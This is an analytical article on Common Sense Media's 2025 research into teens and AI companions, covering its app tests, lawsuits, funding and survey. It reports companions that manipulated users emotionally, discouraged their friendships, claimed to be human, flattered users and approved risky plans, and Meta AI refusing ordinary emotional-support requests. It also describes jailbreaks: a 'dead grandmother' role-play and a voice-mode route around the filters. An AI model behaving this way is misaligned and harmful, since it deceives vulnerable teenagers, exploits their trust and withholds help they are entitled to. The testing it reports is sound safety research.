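# Common Sense Media's 2025 research on teens and AI companions

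## Common Sense Media and AI companions before the studies

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates films, games and technology for families, published two studies of AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners or characters in a story. For the first, testers tried several companion apps with guidance from psychiatrists at Stanford. On April 30 the group announced its conclusion in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use such apps. The second, published in July, was a national survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion. Journalists were still quoting that figure the following January, including Nolan in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

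The study that tested companion apps could find out what they produce when someone pushes them, but not how many teenagers use them or what for. The survey could count users but didn't show what the chatbots told them. Common Sense Media was also lobbying for laws on companions while it did this research, so its history and funding are relevant to how much weight a reader gives either study.

### Common Sense Media and Jim Steyer

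Jim Steyer founded Common Sense Media, which has reviewed media for parents since 2003. He has a law degree from Stanford, worked as an attorney for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and started his first advocacy group, Children Now, in 1988. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's profile *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025), he describes the organization as three nonprofits in one: "We rate, educate, and advocate." According to the same profile, he pitched it in its early days as a combination of Consumer Reports, which tests products, and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, but for children.

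Common Sense Media is best known for its ratings. Its freelance reviewers cover films, games, books, apps and podcasts, and the group says more than 150 million people use its ratings and reviews each year. More recently, it has extended this work to AI products. Reviewers rate each product against eight principles, including child safety, fairness and responsible use of data, and then give it an overall risk level. The group also publishes research on children's media habits and offers a free digital citizenship curriculum, which it says reaches 1.4 million educators in more than 91,000 schools.

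Common Sense Media's lobbying has worked better in California than in Washington. The Chronicle credits the group with several successes there, including an "eraser button" law that requires websites to let minors delete their posts, and a law that stops educational sites from profiting from pupils' data. The group also helped write the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. At the federal level, it was part of a coalition that pushed for the Kids Online Safety Act, which failed to pass in 2024.

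"No one regulated social media until it became so ubiquitous and powerful," Steyer told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He recalled telling his staff, when ChatGPT came out, that they would try to regulate AI companies from the beginning. In the spring of 2025, on the day the risk assessments appeared, he published an opinion piece, *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends* (Steyer, 2025), which called the products unsafe for children and asked lawmakers for "swift, sweeping action". He singled out a California bill that contained what he described as the first proposed ban on AI companions for kids. Common Sense Media had therefore publicly stated what it wanted the law to be before it released the July survey.

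### Funding and ties to AI companies

Common Sense Media is a $34 million organization with about 140 staff, and about half of its revenue comes from philanthropy. The Chronicle lists the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Bezos Family Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation among its foundation donors. Carnegie has given $7.4 million since 2014, and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark has given $10.5 million in recent years. Much of this money came from technology fortunes, but Steyer still criticizes the companies that produced them. He calls Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's company, "the poster child for irresponsible behavior, period."

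The group also gets money from business partners, 21 of which contributed a total of about $10 million in the year before the profile, just under a third of its revenue. Many are cable and streaming companies that pay to show the group's ratings next to their films. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a partner.

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI dates from early 2024. On January 29, Common Sense Media (2024) announced that the two organizations would work on AI guidelines and on educational materials for parents, teachers and young people. They would also choose family-friendly "GPTs", customized versions of ChatGPT, for OpenAI's online store. Steyer and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the deal on stage at a Common Sense event. The partnership's first product, released in November, was a free one-hour course for schoolteachers on using ChatGPT (Common Sense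 Media, 2024).

The amount OpenAI paid is not public, and Common Sense Media declined to give the Chronicle the financial terms. Nothing suggests that the 21 partners split the total evenly, but an even split would come to a little under $500,000 each, or about 1.4% of revenue. Steyer also sits on the board of a for-profit subsidiary that invests in educational technology. Private investors own part of it, according to Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Establishes For-Profit Subsidiary, Common Sense Growth*.

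Common Sense Media responds to concerns about its independence on its page for prospective partners, *Partner with us!*, where it states that its ratings, research and policy positions are "never influenced by partnerships or funding relationships". Steyer says more bluntly that companies need not work with him if they dislike his criticism.

Common Sense Media's *Progress happens when everyone's at the table* lists OpenAI, Google, Apple and Snap as partners, but none of the companion apps' makers. In the April assessments, the reviewers distinguished companions, which they said minors should avoid altogether, from assistants such as ChatGPT, and wrote that a standard assistant "may be less risky" for a teenager who wants someone to listen. OpenAI stood to gain from this distinction, so the partnership is a possible conflict of interest for the 2025 studies. There are ordinary reasons for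 the distinction, though, and Common Sense Media has since criticized assistants too. Its *AI is here. And growing up looks different now* lists a later warning that the major AI chatbots are unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The tie to OpenAI became much closer in January 2026, after both studies, when the two backed a joint ballot measure in California.

### What a social AI companion is

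Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI defined social AI companions by their main purpose, which is to meet users' social needs by simulating a relationship that continues from one conversation to the next. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by contrast, exist mainly to answer questions and do tasks.

Several design choices produce the effect. The chatbot has a name, a personality and often a role, such as friend, mentor or lover. It calls itself "I", gives opinions and describes feelings. Its memory lets it refer back to details the user mentioned earlier, so the exchange feels like a continuing acquaintance. Critics see the same features as means of control. Garcia (2025), a mother whose lawsuit against Character.AI is discussed below, told a Senate committee that the memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

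The reviewers also called the company a "third actor" in what feels like a private conversation between two parties, since it would go out of business if users did not keep coming back. They argued that this gives developers a reason to make companions pleasing, whether or not that benefits users. The reasoning is sound, but most online services, including ChatGPT, also need returning users, and companion developers differ from them mainly in selling the attachment itself.

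The boundary between the two kinds of chatbot is not always clear. People confide in general-purpose assistants, and game makers and social networks have been adding companion-like characters to their products. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected to a 2025 state bill on companion chatbots partly because it didn't clearly define them, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots*.

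### Character.AI, Nomi and Replika

Character.AI, Nomi and Replika come up repeatedly in the April assessments. Character.AI lets users talk, by text or voice, with characters that they or other users have made, many of them modelled on fictional or real people. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. Nolan reported that Google hired both men back in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, without buying the company. Nomi, made by Glimpse.ai, and Replika, made by a California company, are companion apps in the narrower sense. Replika's makers have promoted companions as a remedy for loneliness.

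Character.AI, Nomi and Replika had different age rules in early 2025. Character.AI was the only platform in the tests that admitted teenagers. It gave their accounts extra filters against harmful content but took users' word for their age. Nomi and Replika were for adults and had age gates, and Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told The Markup that his app was not for anyone under 18. A recommendation to keep minors out therefore matched Nomi's and Replika's own rules, so the dispute there was over enforcement, while Character.AI would have had to turn away users it had chosen to admit.

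Character.AI later did much of this itself. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters and introduce age checks. Lawyers for families suing the company worried about how it would carry out the ban and how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect young users who had come to depend on them.

### The Setzer and Texas lawsuits

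Two lawsuits filed in late 2024 made companion chatbots a public issue. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought both suits against Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its two founders and Google.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* summarizes her complaint, which alleged that he began using the Character.AI app shortly after he turned 14 and that his mental health soon declined severely. It also alleged that the designers built the app to manipulate users like him, with a program that posed as a real person and even a lover. He had sexualized conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and Garcia alleged that this chatbot encouraged him to kill himself.

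In the Texas case, the families of two children filed the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on December 9. The complaint alleged that chatbots persuaded J.F., 17, that his parents' limits on screen time were child abuse and eventually suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response, according to Tech Policy Press' *A.F. Et Al. v. Character Technologies, Et Al* (2024). The family of B.R., 11, alleged that the app had exposed her to sexual content for years. Google replied that it was a separate company from Character.AI, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

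Both suits relied partly on strict liability, under which a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for harm without proof that it was careless. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who criticizes this theory. He argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all its consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see.

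No court had ruled on any of these allegations when Common Sense Media released its assessments. Character.AI denied that it was to blame for Setzer's death and had asked the Florida court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The hearing on that request took place the day before the release, as Greenfield noted in *The dangers of AI companions* (2025). The group's reviewers still presented the allegations in both cases as fact, writing without an "allegedly" that a companion "encouraged him to take his own life". The press release gave "documented real-world harms" as one of the grounds for the "Unacceptable" rating. The case for that rating therefore rested partly on claims still in litigation, as well as on what the testers had seen.

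In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's suit go forward. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, the Free Speech Center reported, although she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in its design, but not for claims based on ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism. The ruling was important for product liability law but settled no facts, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

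The Texas case moved more slowly because part of it went to arbitration. An arbitrator found that the company's arbitration clause did not cover one child's claims, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge allowed those claims to resume in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

Neither case reached trial, so no judge or jury has decided whether a chatbot contributed to Setzer's death or to what happened to the two children in Texas. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen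 the case. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, still described the suits as settled in late November.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On December 2 it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by an investment firm, as the winning bidder for the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. The sale still faces a court hearing in December. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories have moved to block it over users' chat histories,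 which they say include those from 2.1 million minors' accounts.

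## The April 2025 tests of companion apps

Common Sense Media's staff signed up and posed as users to find out how companion apps respond to teenagers. They concentrated on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and published a report on each, along with an overview of companion apps in general. The Character.AI report is the most relevant to teenagers because the other two apps were officially for adults.

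### How the testers worked

The testers set up accounts modelled on users of different ages, including 14, 17 and 21, and talked to the chatbots by text and by voice. An early version of Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes teen personas that range "from curious to vulnerable to provocative". The testers tried Character.AI before and after it introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and parental controls in March 2025. They saw few meaningful changes, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI companions aren’t safe for anyone under 18, states blockbuster report* (2025), a copy of a Mashable story.

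Common Sense Media's testers based their prompts on a list of harms published in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024). Zhang, Li and colleagues analysed 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, and sorted the harmful behavior into six categories: relational transgressions (such as manipulation and control), harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. The testers regrouped most of these into five areas and dealt with privacy separately.

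The list linked the tests to problems that real users had complained about, but it can't show how common those problems are. Zhang and colleagues found harmful behavior in 29.3% of the moments they studied, all of which users had thought worth posting.

The reviewers then rated Character.AI against Common Sense Media's eight principles for AI.

| Principle | Risk rating | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
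| Keep kids and teens safe | Unacceptable | Sexual content, dangerous advice, gaps in the teen filters |
| Be effective | Unacceptable | Quick to create attachment, with disclaimers that are easy to ignore |
| Support human connection | Unacceptable | Claims to be real, risk of dependence |
| Prioritize fairness | High | Racist jokes, stereotypes, sexualized images of women |
| Be trustworthy | High | Users may trust a companion more than they should |
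| Use data responsibly | High | Very personal data, some of it exposed in a December 2024 incident |
| Be transparent and accountable | High | No transparency reports |
| Put people first | Moderate | Profit motive, partly offset by new safety features |

Reviewers reach the overall rating, "Unacceptable", by weighing how likely a harm is against how bad it would be, not by averaging the eight ratings. Under the 2026 version of the method, in Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm leads to an "Unacceptable" rating even if it is only "infrequent". The ratings also involve considerable judgment. For example, "Be effective" mainly concerns whether a product works, but Character.AI failed on it partly for being "all too effective at hooking users".

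### Stanford's role

Stanford's Brainstorm lab did early research on companions with Common Sense Media, advised on the testing plan and commented on the final report. The Character.AI report credits two psychiatrists at the lab, Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic, with "input and guidance". Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a study led by the nonprofit's researchers "with the help of Vasan". Some coverage, including Harrison Dupré's *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot*, overstated the university's role by crediting it with the conclusion.

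Both psychiatrists publicly backed the conclusion. Their training qualifies them to judge whether a reply would be dangerous for a troubled teenager, but the published results come from conversations with test accounts, not from a clinical study. The reviewers reported no interviews with teenagers or measurements of their health.

### What the testers found

On Character.AI, chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts modelled on 14- and 17-year-olds, in at least one case after the tester had explicitly claimed to be 14. The chatbots often stated clearly that they were not human, but every test account had several conversations in which a companion claimed to be real, to have feelings or to do human things. Each chat carried a disclaimer that the character was not a real person, but the testers stopped noticing it. They found another disclaimer, behind a small arrow, only when they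 were writing the report.

Some replies endorsed bad decisions. One companion supported a tester posing as a 14-year-old who had decided to drop out of school. In another conversation, the tester described hearing voices, not eating and other signs of mania. The chatbot at first expressed concern, but then dropped it and responded enthusiastically to the idea of a camping trip away from other people. The reviewers linked such failures to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

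Some replies from Replika and Nomi discouraged other relationships. When a tester told a Replika companion that friends thought the two of them talked too much, it answered, "Don’t let what others think dictate how much we talk, okay?" Vasan said she would flag this exchange as "emotionally manipulative behavior" if it happened between two humans. When a tester asked a Nomi companion about a real boyfriend, it called being with someone else "a betrayal" of a promise.

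Character.AI's safeguards often worked. Its text filters refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts. Prompts that clearly suggested a risk of self-harm generally led to a suicide hotline referral or another suitable response, but subtler ones got past the safeguards. Most companions at first steered talk of violence in a positive direction. Companions also corrected testers' false claims about vaccines.

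The worst failures came in voice mode, which works like a phone call. For some testers, the teen filters seemed to stop working in this mode. In one test, the text filter blocked a request for instructions on making a weapon, but a voice companion then provided them. Harrison Dupré got the same result from a different character, so this was probably not an isolated error.

Common Sense Media also said that companions might ease loneliness, let teenagers raise subjects they are not ready to discuss with people they know, offer sensible advice about friendship and peer pressure, and encourage storytelling. The reviewers added that none of their experiences with Character.AI was purely beneficial.

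### From the findings to "no one under 18"

Before the tests, Common Sense Media's guidelines for parents advised against companions for children under 13 and suggested strict time limits and regular check-ins for older children. After the tests, it recommended that nobody under 18 use them. It also asked developers for age assurance that goes beyond asking users how old they are, and called for more research on long-term effects.

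The reviewers first point to how easily the apps produced harmful replies. They argue that teenagers are more likely than adults to act on such replies because they are more impulsive and are still learning how relationships work. Companions also encourage trust, which makes users less likely to question what they read. A child could get around any teen setting by entering a false birth date.

These findings could support better filters and age checks instead of keeping every teenager out, so the reviewers justify the stricter rule by adding that "You can't separate the good from the bad". The same companion will discuss almost anything and play almost any role, so one that helps a shy teenager prepare for a difficult conversation may later act as a lover or approve of leaving school. Whether a user benefits depends on how they use it, how easily they become attached and how vulnerable they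 are.

This claim is less convincing for sexual and dangerous content than for emotional attachment. Character.AI's text filters separated some bad uses from good ones, and the gap between text and voice looks like a fixable fault. Attachment is harder to filter out, because the warmth that comforts a lonely user may also make them dependent. But general-purpose chatbots also discuss almost anything, and Common Sense Media rated those a "moderate" risk for teenagers. Its senior director of AI programs, Robbie Torney, acknowledged that they can be sycophantic too, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025).

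Much therefore depends on whether companies must prove that companions are safe or critics must prove that they are harmful. Vasan compared companions to medicines, which companies must test for safety in children before children can take them. On that view, Character.AI should have shown that its product was safe for teenagers before letting them in, and the critics don't need to prove lasting harm. She also said that children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards". Character.AI compared companions to video games, the internet and violent films, and argued that banning teenagers from those had not worked.

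### Missing counts and selected examples

The Character.AI report does not give the number of conversations or the share that went wrong. It presents selected examples and uses words such as "easily" and "many" instead of rates, so a reader can't tell whether a particular failure happened in half of the attempts or one in fifty.

Some prompts were also designed to get past the filters. For the weapon request, the tester asked the companion to play a dead grandmother who used to recite the instructions at bedtime. Another prompt asked for "brutal honesty", with swearing and no concern for the user's feelings. Almost all companions complied, and the reviewers counted this as verbal abuse. This shows that the chatbots will insult a user on request, which could hurt a vulnerable teenager, but not that they are abusive unprompted. An example about mixing drugs came from an account modelled on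 a 21-year-old, so it doesn't show whether the teen filters work.

Torney told Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* that developers sometimes complain that safety testers have to work hard to find loopholes, but his team had found it "all too easy to circumvent the guardrails". Even one easy failure matters in a product open to children, whatever the average failure rate, because curious teenagers will look for such gaps. If a teenager can escape the filters by switching from typing to talking, the company has a problem to fix.

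Judging how much harm ordinary use does still requires knowing how often chatbots give harmful responses. Meta estimated that sexual content made up less than 0.02% of what its own chatbots sent to users under 18 over 30 days, or fewer than 200 responses in every million. Both this figure and the testers' examples can be accurate, because the figure describes typical use and the examples show what a determined user can get. The examples are good evidence that particular safeguards need fixing, but weaker evidence that companions do most teenagers more harm than good. The report also treats lawsuit allegations as established fact, but this does not strengthen the evidence for that broader claim.

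### The dispute over loneliness

Companion developers often cite two studies to show that their products help lonely people, but the reviewers considered both too short. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* lasted a week. Most of the improvement came on the first day, and a control group without a companion followed a similar pattern. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* surveyed people who had used Replika for more than a month. The reviewers also objected that its data came from 2021, when Replika was not programmed to initiate intimate relationships, and so might not apply to the current app.

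The reviewers were less careful with a study that supported their case. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 adults, whose average age was 39.9. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to hold open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Common Sense Media quoted their finding that people who spent more time using ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less, but inserted "using ChatGPT as a social AI companion" in brackets. The original sentence covers all the participants, and only the personal conversations were meant to resemble companion use.

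The reviewers also didn't mention that loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks. Fang and colleagues warned against crediting ChatGPT with the drop, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot and the season or holidays could explain the change. The finding about heavy users needs similar caution. The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to chat more. Participants who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those in open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

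Common Sense Media concluded that even four weeks is too short to judge whether companions relieve loneliness. By the same standard, its own tests can't show that companions cause loneliness or dependence over time, since they measured the companions' replies rather than their effects on users. The reviewers acknowledged that too little time had passed to understand the long-term risks.

### Responses from companies and civil liberties groups

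Character.AI told journalists that its controls were imperfect but improving, and that teenagers used its platform in very positive ways. It had declined to complete the assessment's disclosure form, which it said asked for "a large amount of proprietary information". In *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*, a CNN story, Duffy reports that a spokesperson hoped the testers had spoken to actual teenage users. This was a fair point, since testers posing as teenagers can't report what real ones get out of the app. The companies had no chance to review the findings before publication, though Common Sense Media's later method includes sharing results with a product's maker first.

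Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, agreed with the recommendation and supported stronger age checks if they preserved users' privacy and anonymity. He also pointed to adults who said Nomi had helped them through trauma or saved their lives. Replika's chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, acknowledged that some people lied to get past its age limit and said the company was looking for better ways to stop them.

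Civil liberties groups objected to how such a limit would be enforced. The Markup reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to a California legislator that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". The letter was about a bill and did not challenge the test results. But enforcing an under-18 rule requires some way to identify minors, and many methods also require adults to prove their age.

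### Later tests with counts

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues supplied some of the missing numbers in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. They tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose ones. One researcher posed as an adolescent in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, and gave each chatbot the same prompts. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

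| Result | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General-purpose chatbots (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate response | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognized the need for further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

These results support Common Sense Media's distinction between companions and general-purpose chatbots, at least in emergencies. They are also more informative about frequency, because the researchers fixed the prompts in advance and counted the successes. But the sample was small, and the researchers tested each chatbot only once in each situation. Nine of the 15 companions were officially for adults. The study did not cover everyday conversation or what teenagers do after reading a reply.

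ParentsTogether Action (2025) tested Character.AI with Heat Initiative, another advocacy group. In 50 hours of conversation, adult researchers recorded 173 instances of emotional manipulation, or about one every 17 minutes, though the count depends on what the groups classed as manipulation. The groups also described some sexual exchanges as "grooming", which Character.AI called a "harmful misnomer" when no second human was involved, Creative Collaboration reported.

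Tests of general-purpose chatbots have produced different results. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes studies in which most chatbots offered crisis resources to simulated young people. It also describes a Center for Countering Digital Hate test in which a chatbot gave harmful responses 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

### Common Sense Media's follow-up tests

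In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Testers reported that it missed signs of crisis and helped plan dangerous activities, while refusing some ordinary requests for emotional support. Some of its companion characters claimed to have seen the user "in the hallway". Because Meta AI is both an assistant and a set of companions, this extended the under-18 recommendation beyond specialist companion apps.

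Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that a larger assessment followed in November, after four months of testing. The testers again worked with Stanford's Brainstorm lab and tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where they could. Common Sense Media (2025) acknowledged that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide. But the chatbots overlooked less obvious signs of conditions such as mania and eating disorders, a failure the testers called "missed breadcrumbs", and their safeguards weakened during long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the use of chatbots for this purpose "Unacceptable".

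In April, Common Sense Media suggested that a standard assistant might be less risky to confide in than an AI companion. In November, it qualified that view and told parents not to let teenagers use any AI chatbot for emotional support. The April tests had relied heavily on individual prompts and striking replies, and the later results suggest that short tests can also miss failures that develop gradually.

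Common Sense Media has since made its method more systematic. Its testers often repeat a prompt to separate usual behavior from rare cases, and products must currently detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* describes automated tests that run alongside the human ones. These changes address the lack of failure rates, but the makers of some tested products now help fund the work.

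In April 2025, Character.AI's spokesperson argued that "banning a new technology for teenagers has never been an effective approach", but the company changed its position that October. Its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was due to take full effect by November 25, according to K-12 Dive. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's aim of setting a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" while still letting young users "discover, play, and create". Character.AI faced lawsuits at the time, so the decision does not prove that the tests were right. It is relevant to the claim that good and bad uses are inseparable, though, because the company tried to separate them by keeping creative features for teenagers and removing open-ended conversations. In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* page still carried the April 2025 assessment and described the platform as one that allowed teenagers.

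## The 2025 survey of teens

On July 16, 2025, Common Sense Media published *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report on a national survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, though that figure depends heavily on what the teenagers took "AI companion" to mean. The report gives the counts and methods that were missing from the group's April tests, in which testers posed as teenagers to see what companion apps would tell them.

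### How NORC drew the sample

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed the teenagers between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Common Sense Media paid for the survey with money from two foundations and two individual donors.

NORC combined two groups of teenagers. The larger group, of 719, came from its AmeriSpeak panel, which it recruits by picking US households at random. This is a probability sample, which means NORC knows each household's chance of selection and can estimate how far off the results may be by chance. The other 341 came from Prodege, whose panel members sign up in response to emails, banners and other invitations. In an opt-in sample like this, each teenager's chance of being included is unknown, and people who volunteer for surveys may spend more time online than others.

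The survey's cumulative response rate was 10.3% for the randomly selected panel. About 26.1% of the households that NORC originally picked joined the panel, 77.8% of those stayed in it, and 50.5% of the teenagers whom NORC then invited completed the survey. Multiplying these three rates gives the cumulative rate. Such a low rate could skew the results if the teenagers who answered use chatbots more or less than those who didn't. The survey also included volunteers, for whom a response rate can't be calculated.

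NORC then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembled the population. If a group makes up 10% of American teenagers but only 5% of a sample, for example, each member counts double. The weights matched the sample to government figures for age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, and parents' education. NORC adjusted the volunteers' weights further to match the population on characteristics related to their answers. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as a greater interest in new technology.

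The survey's margin of error is 4.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so the 72% is compatible with a true figure of about 68% to 76%. A simple random sample of 1,060 people would have a margin of about 3 points, but weighting makes this survey only about as precise as a simple random sample of 540. For results that cover only companion users, the margin is closer to 5 points. The margin does not include errors from misunderstood questions, and Robb and Mann note that statisticians have not agreed on how to calculate it when a sample includes volunteers.

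### The definition of a companion

The teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal, unlike assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. Its examples included chatting about their day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. It listed Character.AI and Replika, with the note "It could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions". It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions.

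This definition covers much more than the apps that Common Sense Media tested in April. It classifies a chatbot as a companion by how someone uses it, whatever its makers intended. This is reasonable, since teenagers do confide in ChatGPT, but the 72% is therefore not the share of teenagers who use the apps that the group rated "Unacceptable". Robb and Mann did not report which platforms the teenagers used and list this as a question for future research.

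Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that the survey's definition of companions included ChatGPT and Claude, but Futurism contrasted the survey's companions with "an assistive, general-use chatbot like ChatGPT". Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, reproduced most of the definition in slides for a later talk, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, but left out the sentence on ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who saw only the slides would reasonably assume that the 72% referred to specialist apps.

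### How often teenagers use companions, and why

The 72% comes from a question about how often teenagers interact with AI companions, and it includes everyone who had ever used one. The other 28% had never used one. Robb and Mann called 52% of teens regular users, meaning they used companions at least a few times a month. That group includes the 21% of all teens who used them a few times a week and the 13% who used them every day.

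NORC also asked how teenagers "use or view" companions and let them choose several answers. Of all teens, 33% chose at least one social purpose. The most common was conversation or social practice (18%), followed by emotional or mental health support (12%), role-playing (12%), friendship (9%) and romantic or flirtatious interactions (8%). Michigan Public's headline *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) is therefore wrong about flirting.

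A larger share, 46%, chose "as a tool or program". Robb and Mann call this group both "nearly half" and "the majority", and write that these teenagers see companions "primarily" as tools. The question did not ask for a main use, so the same teenager could have chosen both "tool" and "friend".

Teens who used AI companions could give up to three reasons for doing so. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Fewer chose advice (18%), constant availability (17%) or not being judged (14%), and only 6% said companions helped them feel less lonely.

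Among teens who used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with companions. Another 13% split their time equally, and 6% spent more time with companions.

The results on social skills are harder to interpret. Among users, 39% said they had applied skills practised with a companion in real life, most often starting conversations. But only about a quarter of users (18% of all teens) used companions for conversation or social practice. The question listed everyday skills such as giving advice and expressing emotions, so some teenagers may have chosen things they would have done anyway. The survey did not test whether their skills had improved.

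### Shares of users and shares of all teens

Some of these percentages describe all 1,060 respondents, while others describe only the 758 (72%) who had used a companion. Multiplying a share of users by 0.72 converts it to a share of all teens. For example, 33% of users had chosen to talk to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious, which is about 24% of all teens.

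| What users reported | Share of users | Approximate share of all teens |
|---|---|---|
| Applied social skills practised with a companion | 39% | 28% |
| Felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | 24% |
| Chose a companion over a person for something important or serious | 33% | 24% |
| Shared personal or private information | 24% | 17% |
| Spent more time with companions than with friends | 6% | 4% |

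Common Sense Media's web page for the report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), presents two figures for teens who use AI companions as if they applied to all teens. It states that "a third of teens" have chosen companions over humans for serious conversations and that a quarter have shared personal information. The press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), lists its main findings under separate headings for teens and for teen users, and correctly reports the figure for serious conversations as a share of users.

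A different problem with the satisfaction figures is that they may include answers from teens who had never used a companion. Robb and Mann reported that 31% of teens find conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends (21% about the same and 10% more satisfying), while 67% find them less satisfying. The chart's stated base is all 1,060 respondents, about 300 of whom had never used a companion and so had nothing to compare. Only 2% gave no response, so if the stated base is right, nearly all of these non-users must have answered the question.

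Non-users' answers could change the result considerably. If all of them chose "less satisfying", the 31% of respondents who were at least as satisfied would make up about 43% of users. If the label is wrong and only users answered, 31% of users would be about 22% of all teens. Robb used the same label in his later slides, so it may well be correct, but neither document explains how non-users could answer the question.

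*One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025), an Education Week article, reported that about a third of users found companions more satisfying than friends. That changes both the group the figure describes and the finding, because only 10% of respondents said "more satisfying".

The figures on trust also include teens who don't use companions. Half of respondents were counted as not trusting companions' information or advice, including those who answered "a little". Another 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it "quite a bit" or "completely". Trust was higher among 13- and 14-year-olds (27%) than among older teens (20%). Non-users may avoid companions because they distrust the technology, so these results don't show how sceptical users are.

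### Doubts about the 72% figure

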